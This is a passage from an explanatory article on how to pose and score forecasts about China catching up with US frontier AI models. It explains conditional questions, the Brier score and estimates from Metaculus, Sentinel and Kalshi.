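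Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress. The 90-day requirement prevents a Chinese company from settling the question with a brief lead between two American releases. The shortest lag Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025 was four months. The question about a 12-month lead counts forward from 2028, as Anthropic's better scenario does, so it will be answered a year later.

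The questions would still need to specify which version of Epoch AI's index counts, because Epoch sometimes recalculates it. They should also say which country an adapted model counts toward. In August, the American company Abacus.AI had a modified version of Kimi K3 that scored higher than K3 on a coding test. That version would count as Chinese if models were assigned to the country of the company that trained the original.

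The policy conditions leave out much of what Anthropic wants, including action against distillation. Adding every request would match its scenario better, but it would also make the conditions less likely to be met and the question more likely to lapse. U.S. rules also don't fully determine China's chip supply, since Beijing can block H200s even if Washington allows them. A forecaster more interested in the effect of the chips could instead use Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of new compute as the condition.

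A forecaster can make sure that at least one forecast is testable by also estimating the overall chance of each outcome, whether or not the condition is met. For example, someone might give a 50 per cent chance that the licences remain available, a 10 per cent chance that China overtakes the United States if they do, and a 2 per cent chance if they don't. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 6 per cent, and readers can score that forecast in 2028 whatever Washington does.

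### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 70 per cent forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.7², or 0.49. If the event does happen, the same forecast scores 0.09. A 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

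Exaggeration worsens a forecaster's Brier score on average (lower scores are better). Suppose an advocate privately thinks China has a 30 per cent chance of overtaking but announces 70 per cent to alarm Congress. If 30 per cent is right, the announced forecast has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.37. The honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible. The exaggerated forecast would still score better if China did overtake, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

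A good score also means little if the question was easy or loosely worded. On Metaculus, 37 forecasters gave *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) an 81 per cent chance of resolving "yes". It did so in February 2024, five weeks after opening, which gave them a Brier score of 0.036. Yet on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. "Frontier" in the question must have meant something less than the best model in the world, so the score is no evidence that those forecasters could predict a Chinese lead.

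### Estimates from forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms at least give probabilities, which Anthropic's scenarios lack. In mid-2026 Sentinel, a group of forecasters who track global risks, gave a 73 per cent chance (with a range of 65 to 80 per cent) that a Chinese model would score at least 160, about the level of Anthropic's Fable, on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.07 if such a model appears in time and 0.53 if it doesn't.

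Sentinel's forecasters had estimated in April that an open model would match Mythos on about 15 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028. When a reader asked about the difference between the two forecasts, one of the forecasters replied that they seemed consistent and that a chip shortage could stop the trend. Both forecasts concern a fixed level of ability, so China could reach 160 by March and still be behind, because American developers will have had more than nine months since Fable's release to make further progress.

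Elon Musk expected a Chinese model in the class of Anthropic's Fable "probably" in the first quarter of 2027, and the head of Z.ai said it would take less time, Tom's Hardware reports. Neither gave an exact probability. Musk runs a competitor of Anthropic, and Z.ai would like customers to wait for its next model, but both forecasts will be easy to check if people first agree on a test for whether a model is in Fable's class.

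Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, has a market on which company's model will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December 2026. In late August nobody was bidding on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's contract, which would pay a dollar if the company won, cost nearly 60 cents, implying a chance of almost 60 per cent. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 37 per cent, and companies without a Kalshi contract 9.5 per cent. The market covers one skill on one day, so it is weak evidence of how far China lags the United States overall.

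Metaculus asked about the lag more directly, but in terms of training compute, in *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023). The question concerns a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 needed. The median forecast was that a Chinese developer would follow 11.6 months after a Western one, and half of the predicted probability lay between 6.6 and 16.1 months. Only 14 people took part, and the question closed to new forecasts in January 2025, so the estimate does not reflect K3, the H200 licences or the November rule. A Chinese company could also match a Western model's ability with a smaller training run, which would shorten the lag that Anthropic describes without changing the answer to this question.
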